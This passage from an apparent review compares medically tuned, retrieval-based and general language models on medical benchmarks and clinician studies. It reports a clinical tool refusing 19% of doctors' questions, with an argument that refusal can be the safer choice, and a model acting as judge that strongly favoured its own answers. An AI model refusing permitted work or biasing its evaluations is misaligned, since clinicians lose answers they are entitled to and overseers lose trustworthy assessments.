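Retrieval did much better in *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), which tested models on writing the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones. In one condition, a model received only the title and worked through sub-questions from memory. In another, it also received the abstracts of all the studies that the meta-analysis had pooled. In a third, more realistic condition, a search program had to find abstracts among 25,000, of which only 2,250 belonged to the 81 meta-analyses.

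Three language models compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5. These are the averages for the larger Gemma and MedGemma, with 27 billion weights each:

| Material supplied | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| All the right abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Search, 5 abstracts per sub-question | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
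| Search, 10 abstracts per sub-question | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |

The right abstracts added 0.81 to Gemma's score, twice what medical tuning added. They also cut MedGemma's lead from a statistically significant 0.40 to 0.14, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues conclude that supplied sources largely neutralise the benefit of tuning. Some benefit remained, since MedGemma still led by 0.31 when the program searched for five abstracts at a time. Qwen3 8B, the much smaller general model that matched MedGemma in Medmarks, matched it again here, at 2.72, when both had the right abstracts.

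Nine annotators, none of them doctors, also scored conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses. They were pharmacists, biologists and holders of a master's degree in biohealth, with about two years of experience each. They gave MedGemma a lead of 0.43 without sources and 0.15 with them, but neither lead was statistically significant in this small sample.

MedMeta's design favours retrieval. Ha and colleagues used a language model to screen candidate meta-analyses and kept only those whose conclusions it could infer from the abstracts, so the supplied sources nearly always contained the answer. In Buskila's experiment, the passages came from explanations of a different exam and could easily contain nothing useful. MedMeta's models were also nearly seven times as large as Buskila's.

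Retrieval has a serious weakness, because models can repeat false claims in the sources they are given. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all the models turned the false claims into fluent conclusions. Their scores fell to between 0.98 and 1.19, lower than when they wrote a conclusion directly from the title. MedGemma, at 1.00, did no better than Gemma. The test was harsh, since the models had no correct abstract for comparison, but they would have done better relying on their own knowledge.

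### Questions about heart recordings

Tuning and retrieval are easier to compare when both draw on the same texts. *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) compared them this way for electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. Llama 3.3 70B wrote question-answer pairs from the specialist literature, and the researchers tuned two Llama 3.1 models on them with a memory-saving form of LoRA. For retrieval, the untuned versions of those two models searched the same literature. The search fetched 20 chunks, and a second model, which reads each chunk together with the question, kept the best five. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a general model from Anthropic, answered without tuning or retrieval.

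These are the percentages of correct answers to 534 multiple-choice questions that an expert had checked:

| Model | Untuned | Tuned | Untuned, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.5 | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81.7 | – | – |

Tuning and retrieval helped about equally, and both made the 8-billion-weight model outperform Claude. But a language model had written the questions from the same literature and in the same way as the training pairs, so they favored the tuned and retrieval models over Claude.

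The order changed when one cardiologist wrote 50 questions and marked the answers. Claude and the small Llama with retrieval answered all ten factual questions correctly, and the tuned models gave no completely wrong answers to them. On the 40 harder questions, which asked for lists or relationships between findings, the tuned models did slightly worse than their own base models and gave more completely wrong answers. Both Llama models with retrieval performed about as well as Claude. Ahrens and colleagues attribute the tuned models' weakness to training pairs that were too simple and too alike. The test is small and relies on one cardiologist, but its questions are closer to those a doctor would ask than the multiple-choice questions are.

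Automatic measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer gave a third order, with the tuned models first and retrieval last, behind the untuned models. Tuning had taught the models the style of the reference answers, and these measures give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, then marked free-text answers to 417 questions and put Claude first and the large tuned Llama second. A human expert checked a sample and found that every answer DeepSeek-R1 had marked correct was correct, but so were nearly half of those it had marked wrong.

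Tuning seems to work best when users ask questions that look like the training pairs. Retrieval works better for new kinds of question, provided that the library covers the subject and the answer depends on documented facts. Retrieval is therefore the better method to try first for doctors who ask open questions about published knowledge. The evidence on combining the two is mixed. MedGemma, when given the right abstracts, had the best score of any Gemma model in MedMeta, but retrieval did not help it on MedQA. Ahrens and colleagues recommend testing the combination in electrocardiography.

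### When a guideline changes

Medical knowledge changes as new evidence appears. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this concept drift and gives the example of the criteria for overbasalization, which means raising a patient's dose of long-acting insulin past the point where it helps. A model that learned the old criteria will keep applying them until someone intervenes.

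Suppose that a new guideline replaces drug A with drug B as the first treatment for an infection. With retrieval, the hospital deletes the old passage, adds the new one and computes its embedding, and the model can use it from the next question on. It is harder to find every other passage that still recommends drug A, in older textbooks or local protocols, and the search may return any that remain alongside the new advice. The MedMeta test with reversed abstracts suggests that the model would not recognise a passage as outdated. This tendency to follow retrieved text is useful once the library is correct, since the model will probably follow the new guideline even if its weights favour the old one.

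Updating a tuned model takes more work. The developer has to find the training pairs that mention drug A, rewrite them, train again and repeat the tests, because new training can change unrelated answers. The base model will usually have been trained on far more text about drug A than the new pairs contain, so some of the old advice may survive. LoRA reduces the computation needed for training but doesn't reduce the testing. Ahrens and colleagues count easy updating as a clear advantage of retrieval over tuning, which requires costly retraining.

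A hospital that uses a frontier model cannot correct the model's weights when a guideline changes, and has to wait for the company to release a new version. In the meantime, it can paste the new guideline into the prompt or let the model search the web, which are both forms of retrieval.

Researchers also disagree about whether tuning can teach a model new facts. Ahrens and colleagues write that many once believed tuning mainly changed the style of answers, and that newer work shows training on question-answer pairs can add knowledge. Their own multiple-choice results support this, at least for questions close to the training material. But they also cite a 2025 *NEJM AI* article by Wu, Wu and Zou, on the limits of commercial tuning for new and updated medical facts, as finding no significant improvement. Customers who tune a company's model through its service control few of the settings,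 so tuning may be more limited there than with open models. Either way, tuning is a poor choice for facts that change every year.

### Medical products against frontier models

Many doctors already use specialised products. OpenEvidence is a question-answering service that carries advertising and is free for verified US clinicians. UpToDate Expert AI is part of a subscription reference service. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared both with general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, which used newer general models and added a test marked by doctors.

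The study has three stages: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench conversations, and 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the in-house GPT service of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. In the last stage, 12 doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors marked each answer. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores for the first two stages, and the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies, has those for the third:

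| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Clinicians' questions, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models led in every stage, but by very different margins. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. On the clinicians' questions, the two products did no better than the free summary at the top of a Google search.

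The reviewers criticized HealthBench most heavily. OpenAI built it, an OpenAI model did all the marking in the first version of the study, and an OpenAI model came first. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but one reviewer still found this circular because those were the three general models being compared. The researchers agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

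A reviewer also objected that the general models had probably seen MedQA and HealthBench questions in training. Vishwanath and colleagues accepted that this was possible. They had added the 100 clinicians' questions, which were unpublished, partly for this reason. The general models led on those too.

The researchers reached the general models through programming interfaces but typed questions into the products' web pages, where hidden instructions and length limits can affect the answers. They said the products offered no other access. They declined a reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, because these are part of what a doctor gets from a product. The timing favoured the general models, which answered in February 2026, while the products' answers to the MedQA and HealthBench questions dated from September to November 2025.

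The doctors flagged harmful content and invented facts at rates that did not differ significantly between the systems. UpToDate refused 19% of the clinicians' questions, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. Refusing can be the safe choice when the sources have no answer, so a high refusal rate is not necessarily a fault. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity and, in Vishwanath and colleagues' tally of the doctors' written complaints, drew 13 of the 18 about disorganised answers. It also drew 12 of the 33 about missing safety information, which casts doubt on the researchers' view, based on the clarity score, that its weakness was communication and not knowledge. Doctors did not have to leave comments, so the tally is only a rough guide.

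The scoring was noisy. Two scores for the same answer were within one point of each other about nine times in ten, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale. A stricter measure of agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect. The averages are more trustworthy, because all 12 doctors independently ranked the general models above the products.

Both vendors rejected the study. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce the study and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The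 researchers published their marking scheme and some sample questions, but not all 100 questions. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require. He declined to comment further.

The study by Vishwanath and colleagues cannot show whether medical tuning helped or hurt the two products. The companies do not disclose which base models they use or how they trained them, and a reviewer described both products as retrieval systems. The researchers also let the three stronger general models search the web. The results still give a hospital a reason to ask for evidence before paying for a specialised product. The reviewers pointed out that a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one on NOHARM, a benchmark of clinical safety.

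### A second comparison with the opposite winner

OpenEvidence won a comparison with newer general models that appeared in the same month. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They recruited 149 US doctors to compare answers in pairs, without naming the systems, and matched each doctor to questions in their own specialty. The result is a win difference:

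win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

A system that wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of +25 points. These are the results when doctors saw the text of the answers without citations:

| System | Accuracy | Usefulness in care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

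OpenEvidence also came first for source quality, completeness and how easily a doctor could verify the answer. The general models had web search here too.

Length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of comparisons, and every system, including GPT-5.5, won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was longer. Doctors took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five qualities, so they probably did not check every fact. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

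OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions and ran the survey, and Spichak reports that it paid the doctors. It wrote to 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.2% finished the survey. About half of those who finished already had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the rest. Feng and colleagues, who do not work for the company, set the analysis plan in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings.

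In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that did better. General models gave better answers to questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked a GPT service, and OpenEvidence gave better answers to questions its own users had asked it. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask the two tools different kinds of question. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated research centre and uses both, told Spichak that he goes to OpenEvidence for a simple fact such as a drug dose and to a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

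The method of marking also matters. Both studies used HealthBench questions. When language models marked the answers against a checklist, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model. When specialists compared whole answers, it ranked first, with a win difference of +14.1 on accuracy. The samples and model versions differed, but a reversal this large suggests that the two methods favour different qualities. Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs. The models usually agreed with the specialists about the best system but not about the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

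A hospital choosing between these approaches would learn more by having its own specialists blindly grade answers to a sample of its doctors' questions than by relying on either study.

### Coordinating general models

Microsoft's MAI-DxO tries to improve diagnosis by organising how general models work on a case, without medical tuning. The company first described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, 2025). *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

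In the accompanying benchmark, SDBench, a model must gather the evidence itself by asking questions and requesting tests step by step, and the benchmark estimates what the tests would cost. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, MAI-DxO works through each case as a simulated panel of experts. The doctors each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's reasoning, and the program weighs the expected value of the next test against its price.

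The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On records of patients admitted through US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Microsoft also says that MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of that of existing systems.

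The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks. 박 relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle such cases. The score of 36% may reflect the rarity of the diseases more than the quality of the doctors.

How much the coordination adds depends on the underlying model. Nori found that coordination improved models from the OpenAI, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that results vary strongly with the model and that gains in emergency cases are limited, which suggests that a strong general model alone would have diagnosed many of the emergency patients correctly. Llama's weights are public, so a hospital could in principle use the method on its own servers, with or without medical tuning.

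MAI-DxO's main results show that developers can get high diagnostic scores from general models by changing the procedure without changing the weights. They do not settle which approach diagnoses better, because they compare MAI-DxO with doctors rather than with a medically tuned model. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the evaluation was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors treating real patients.

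## Do better test scores mean better diagnoses in the clinic?

A model that answers more exam questions correctly will not necessarily diagnose more patients correctly. Exam questions have a fixed format and may have appeared in the model's training data. They include findings that a doctor would have to ask for, almost always describe someone who is ill, and leave out the person who has to act on the answer. Each of these features can make a model look better than it would be in a clinic. They affect fine-tuned and general models alike, but most of the measurements come from general models.

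### Questions seen in training, and fixed options

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training text. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. Suppose that a model can solve 60% of the MedQA questions and has memorised the answers to a tenth of them. Its score will be:

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64

Those four extra points are as large as many of the gains that Ren and colleagues found from tuning. A test question can also enter a tuned model's training data in two ways, through the web text used to train its base model and through the tuning data, which often come from the same exams.

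A developer who has the training text can search it for test questions, as Chen and colleagues did for HuatuoGPT-o1. Outsiders cannot do this with most commercial models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) instead tested for memorisation by giving GPT-4 the opening of each of the 20 published patient cases in their experiment and asking it to continue. The continuations bore little resemblance to the originals, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised the wording. But it could still have learned the diagnoses, perhaps from discussions of the cases elsewhere, which this test would not detect.

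Writing new cases is a better safeguard against contamination. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten new scenarios for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of how the public uses language models. Three general models given the full text of each scenario named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts. Contamination therefore cannot explain all of the skill models show on exams, at least for familiar conditions such as pneumonia and gallstones.

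Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that scores can depend on the order of the options. Warner and colleagues ran almost all of the multiple-choice tests in Medmarks three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. A model that knows the answers should score about the same each time. Small models' scores tended to vary more than large models' scores, but shuffling also affected frontier models. On M-ARC, a small benchmark, the scores of xAI's Grok 4 differed by 11 points across these three runs. When the researchers repeated the test without shuffling, the difference fell to 2 points. The difference also fell from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

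Adding a wrong option also lowers scores. MedBullets, a set of exam-style questions, comes in four-option and five-option versions. Some loss is inevitable with five options because guessing becomes harder. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options and 68% with five. Even a model that knew nothing would lose only five points, from 25% to 20%. Warner and colleagues found that small models lost the most, and attributed this to weaker confidence in the right answer.

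Medmarks includes only six medically tuned models, and the pattern that Warner and colleagues describe concerns model size, not tuning. The MedBullets scores that Wu and colleagues reported for MedReason allow a comparison of tuned and untuned models. Untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.2 points lower with five answer options than with four. The drop was 5.2 points after tuning on the MedReason data and 3.6 after tuning on the HuatuoGPT-o1 data. Guessing would explain about three points of each drop, so the extra option seems to have misled all three versions, and tuning helped only a little. But Wu and colleagues reported two different scores for the untuned model, so a difference of a point or two means little.

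The format can also make a tuned model look worse than it is. Warner and colleagues noticed that small and medically tuned models were more likely to ignore instructions on how to write the answer, so a strict grading program would mark some correct answers wrong. They wrote a more lenient one that accepts the option's letter, its text or both. Stricter tests may therefore underestimate what tuned models know.

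### Findings the model has to ask for

Whoever writes an exam question has already decided which findings matter. Hospital records are messier, and Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, tested models on 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that Ren and colleagues used for MR-Bench. They compared 21 models, of which 20 were general and one, Google's MedLM, was tuned for medicine. The patients had an average of 14.4 diagnosis codes each. The models suggested diagnoses, and another language model compared them with the codes in the patient's billing record. The result was a hit rate:

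hit rate = diagnoses found ÷ (diagnoses found + diagnoses missed)

The best model, Gemini 2.5, found 5,767 of 5,921 diagnoses, or 97.4%. Those 5,767 were 40% of the patients' 14,403 codes. The judge, GPT-4.1, had excluded 8,482 of the codes (59%), mostly because it classified them as impossible to infer from the text. Some were not diagnoses at all, such as homelessness. The extracts also lacked the patients' earlier diagnoses, medicines, physical examinations and heart recordings, so a model could not detect an irregular heart rhythm.

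A model cannot fairly be blamed for missing a disease when its input contained no sign of it. A doctor, however, would have examined the patient or ordered the heart recording. One of the prompts told the models to suggest further tests, but good suggestions do not raise the hit rate.

Scores also depended heavily on which model marked the answers. GPT-4o scored between 99.3% and 99.5% when GPT-4 Turbo marked its answers and 93.0% when the stricter GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4 Turbo had credited a model with finding ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, because the model had mentioned mild heart failure, which can lead to such rhythms. No clinician checked the marking. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for Rhazes AI, acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo's leniency probably inflated the scores.

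MedLM was included only in the round that GPT-4 Turbo graded. It scored 98.7% with one prompt, level with several general models, and 92.9% with another, the lowest score in the round. The two prompts differed slightly in their instructions for naming the diagnoses. A ranking of tuned and general models on these records would therefore depend on a few words in the prompt.

MIMIC-IV records still contain the results of tests that doctors chose to order. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can collect the findings themselves. They took 1,387 diagnostic cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removed the answer options, and sorted the facts of each case into a record with 24 fields, which resident physicians corrected. Each model diagnosed every case twice, once after reading the full record and once after questioning a patient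 played by the language model DeepSeek-Chat. In the second version, the model being tested started with a short note and had at most 20 turns before it had to name a diagnosis.

These are the percentages of correct diagnoses for some of the 15 models:

| Model | Type | Full record | Conversation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 67.5 | 31.6 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | General | 66.1 | 27.1 | 39.0 |
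| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 63.5 | 24.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General | 63.0 | 28.8 | 34.2 |
| HuatuoGPT | Tuned | 60.6 | 35.9 | 24.8 |
| UltraMedical (Llama 3) | Tuned | 50.0 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Tuned | 48.0 | 19.9 | 28.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Tuned | 45.0 | 16.8 | 28.2 |

The tuned models lost fewer points than the general models, but mainly because three of the four started much lower. Those three kept 37% to 44% of their full-record accuracy, compared with 39% to 47% for the four general models. HuatuoGPT, the fourth tuned model, kept 59%, and only a few models matched its accuracy in conversation. The general model Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate in conversation, at 42%.

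Mohamed and colleagues found that the models asked sensible questions but not enough useful ones. Judges rated 90% to 99% of the questions as relevant, but the conversations covered only 10% to 37% of the fields in the record. GPT-4o covered 10% over an average of nearly 14 turns. Most conversations ended before the turn limit, and allowing more than 6 to 12 turns did not improve the diagnosis further. Covering more fields did not reliably help either. Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy but covered only 14% of them, so which questions a model asks seems to matter more than how many.

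Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Hx2Dx*, using 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. At each of up to 50 turns, it can question the patient, request an examination or test, or give its final diagnosis. A program returns only results that the original doctors recorded, including the published scans, and reports any other test as unavailable. Every model was less accurate this way than when it received the whole case at once. Weaker models closed much of the gap to the strongest ones when they had the right questions. The study groups models by size and by whether their weights are public, not by medical training.

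The size of the loss on this benchmark is uncertain for two reasons. The cases date from 1992 to 2026, so many were probably in the models' training text. A full case is easier to recognise than a one-sentence complaint, so accuracy may fall partly because the models no longer recall the published case, which would overstate the loss. But the benchmark may also understate it, because getting a result for a requested test hints that the real doctors thought the test worthwhile, and a model would not get that hint in a clinic.

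Some general models do better in conversation than on written cases. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a set of 333 simulated clinical tasks, GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate when it gathered information itself than when it received a summary of the patient's history. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell by 34.5 points and DeepSeek-v4-flash by 46.2, after both had scored about 64% on the summaries. The summary held only what a patient might report on arrival, so a model that asked good questions could learn more than it contained. In MedRoundsQA, by contrast, the record was complete. An exam would not have predicted the 11-point gap between the two DeepSeek models in conversation (29.4% and 18.0%), because their scores on the written cases were nearly identical.

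KlinikeBench also has a stricter pass mark. Two newer general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, met it on only 28% and 34% of the tasks. With no limit on the number of steps, they still met it on only 36% and 38%.

Developers have begun to train models to interview patients, which ordinary question-answer pairs don't let them practise. Baichuan-M3 trained by interviewing simulated patients, and *Note2Chat* (2026) uses medical notes to teach models to take a history.

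### How common the disease is

Suppose that a model checks patients for one disease and is right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who do not. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is also 90%. The chance that a flagged patient is really ill depends on how common the disease is:

| Of 1,000 patients | 2% have the disease | 50% have the disease |
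|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20 | 500 |
| Ill and flagged | 18 | 450 |
| Healthy but flagged | 98 | 50 |
| All flagged | 116 | 500 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 16% | 90% |

The same calculation works for any disease:

share of flagged patients who are ill = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. At 2%, the healthy outnumber the ill by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy can produce more false alarms than real cases. A negative result is much more reliable than a flag, since only two of the 884 patients the model does not flag are ill.

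This arithmetic applies equally to tuned and general models, but it affects what a developer should try to improve. At 2% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% would lift the share of correct alarms only from 16% to 17%, while raising specificity to 99% instead would lift it to 65%. Exams mostly measure sensitivity, because nearly every diagnostic question describes a patient with a disease.

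The MIMIC-IV study did not count false alarms either. Sarvari and Al-fagih point out that a patient lacks almost every disease that exists, so specificity would be close to 100% for any model. Suppose there are 10,000 possible diseases and a patient has 14. A model that finds all 14 and wrongly adds 20 others has a hit rate of 100% and a specificity of 99.8%, yet only 14 of its 34 diagnoses, or 41%, are right. The researchers could not calculate the share of diagnoses that were right because a billing record does not list every condition a patient has, so a suggestion missing from it may still be correct. They limited the length of the answers to discourage long lists. A doctor who had to follow up every suggestion would still need to know how many were wrong.

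In practice, a patient who comes to a doctor with typical symptoms is much more likely to have the disease than a person picked at random. Further tests also help. If the 116 flagged patients had a second, independent test that was also right 90% of the time, about 16 of the ill and 10 of the healthy would test positive again, so 62% of those flagged twice would be ill. A second language model would probably help less, since models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. A model's stated confidence can mislead in the same way, because calibration measured where half the patients are ill will not hold where only 2% are.

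### Members of the public using a model

Bean and colleagues show that people using a model can be much less accurate than the model alone. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK scenarios that described symptoms and background as if they were the reader's own. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what to do on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

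On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and had significantly higher odds (1.76 times) of naming a relevant condition.

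In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, so about a quarter of the models' accuracy had already been lost during the conversations. One reason was that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also answered similar messages inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in much the same words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

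Accuracy fell further when people chose which of the models' suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked out 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that a model could score above 80% on them while participants using it scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o told to act as patients without medical knowledge, these simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and struggled with different scenarios than people did. This weakens every benchmark that relies on simulated patients, including MedRoundsQA and Hx2Dx.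 A simulated patient answers each question from its script, while real patients, according to *MTDiag* (2026), routinely misunderstand questions, forget things or describe their symptoms badly. The large losses in those benchmarks may therefore be even larger with real patients.

The study used models from 2024 and people who were not ill, and the £2.25 payment gave participants little reason to persist. Bean and colleagues accept that newer or medically tuned models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. They say it is unclear whether people would get better answers from such models or whether the gap between benchmark scores and people's results would only widen. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that the main problem was the models' lack of medical knowledge, which is what most tuning adds.

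A patient's background can matter as well. In MedRoundsQA, models diagnosed the same cases 7 to 8 points less accurately when the simulated patient spoke like someone with little education than when the patient seemed highly educated. The MedGuard benchmark varied the patient's race and sex instead. According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), its developers tested 16 general and medical models on 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, robustness, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation. Knowledge scores were consistently higher than safety scores.

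To test how race and sex affected predictions, the MedGuard team wrote cases that were identical except for the patient's demographic details. Fifty questions asked for the risk of death and fifty for the cost of care, and a model passed only if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Sex can legitimately affect a forecast of survival, so not every change is an error. A different forecast for the same illness is harder to justify when only the patient's race has changed. Telling the models to behave safely brought small and inconsistent improvements. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the questions did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison. The university's account gives no separate results for the medical models, so it does not show whether tuning made them more or less safe.

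### Doctors using a model

Doctors should be better at judging a model's suggestions, but that depends partly on how the model presents them. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their answers without any options to choose from. They worked alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a general model. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

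| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without advice, in points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning steps | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

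Only the reasoning steps gave a significant gain, as the intervals for the plain diagnosis and the ranked list include zero. The ranked list was also the riskiest format when GPT-4 was wrong, because most radiologists then adopted its first suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of others. Diagnostic models commonly produce such a list, and top-k accuracy counts it as correct if any of its first k diagnoses is right.

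The reasoning steps may not explain all of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis and in 13 when only the first item of its list was counted. In the cases where the three kinds of advice were all right or all wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning steps and 95.8% with the list, and the steps no longer showed a significant benefit. However, restricting the analysis this way removed the cases in which advice was most likely to make a difference. The steps still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It is also uncertain how well radiologists resist wrong advice that includes reasoning steps, because GPT-4 gave such advice in only four cases.

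The experiment is a warning for developers who tune models to write out their reasoning, because radiologists seem to have accepted diagnoses they found convincing without penalising faulty explanations. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's steps followed its advice 94.0% of the time when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, and 90.8% of the time when both were right. Tuned models can also produce a right answer with a wrong explanation, as the MedReason model did when it chose the right diabetes drug but put it in the wrong class. In every group, the radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone, even when its advice helped them.

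Other trials with clinicians have found benefits of different sizes. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly gave half of 68 students access to a language model. Those students ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Students probably gain more than specialists because they know less about rare diseases. The trial had only two groups, so it cannot separate the effect of medical tuning from the effect of having any model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence that such access improves clinicians' accuracy in realistic settings "limited and mixed".

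These studies relied on written cases, past records or simulated patients. None was a prospective trial of a medically tuned model, which would enrol patients before their diagnosis is known and compare their care with and without the model's help. The closest evidence for a tuned model is the MedFound reader study, in which clinicians also worked from written cases.

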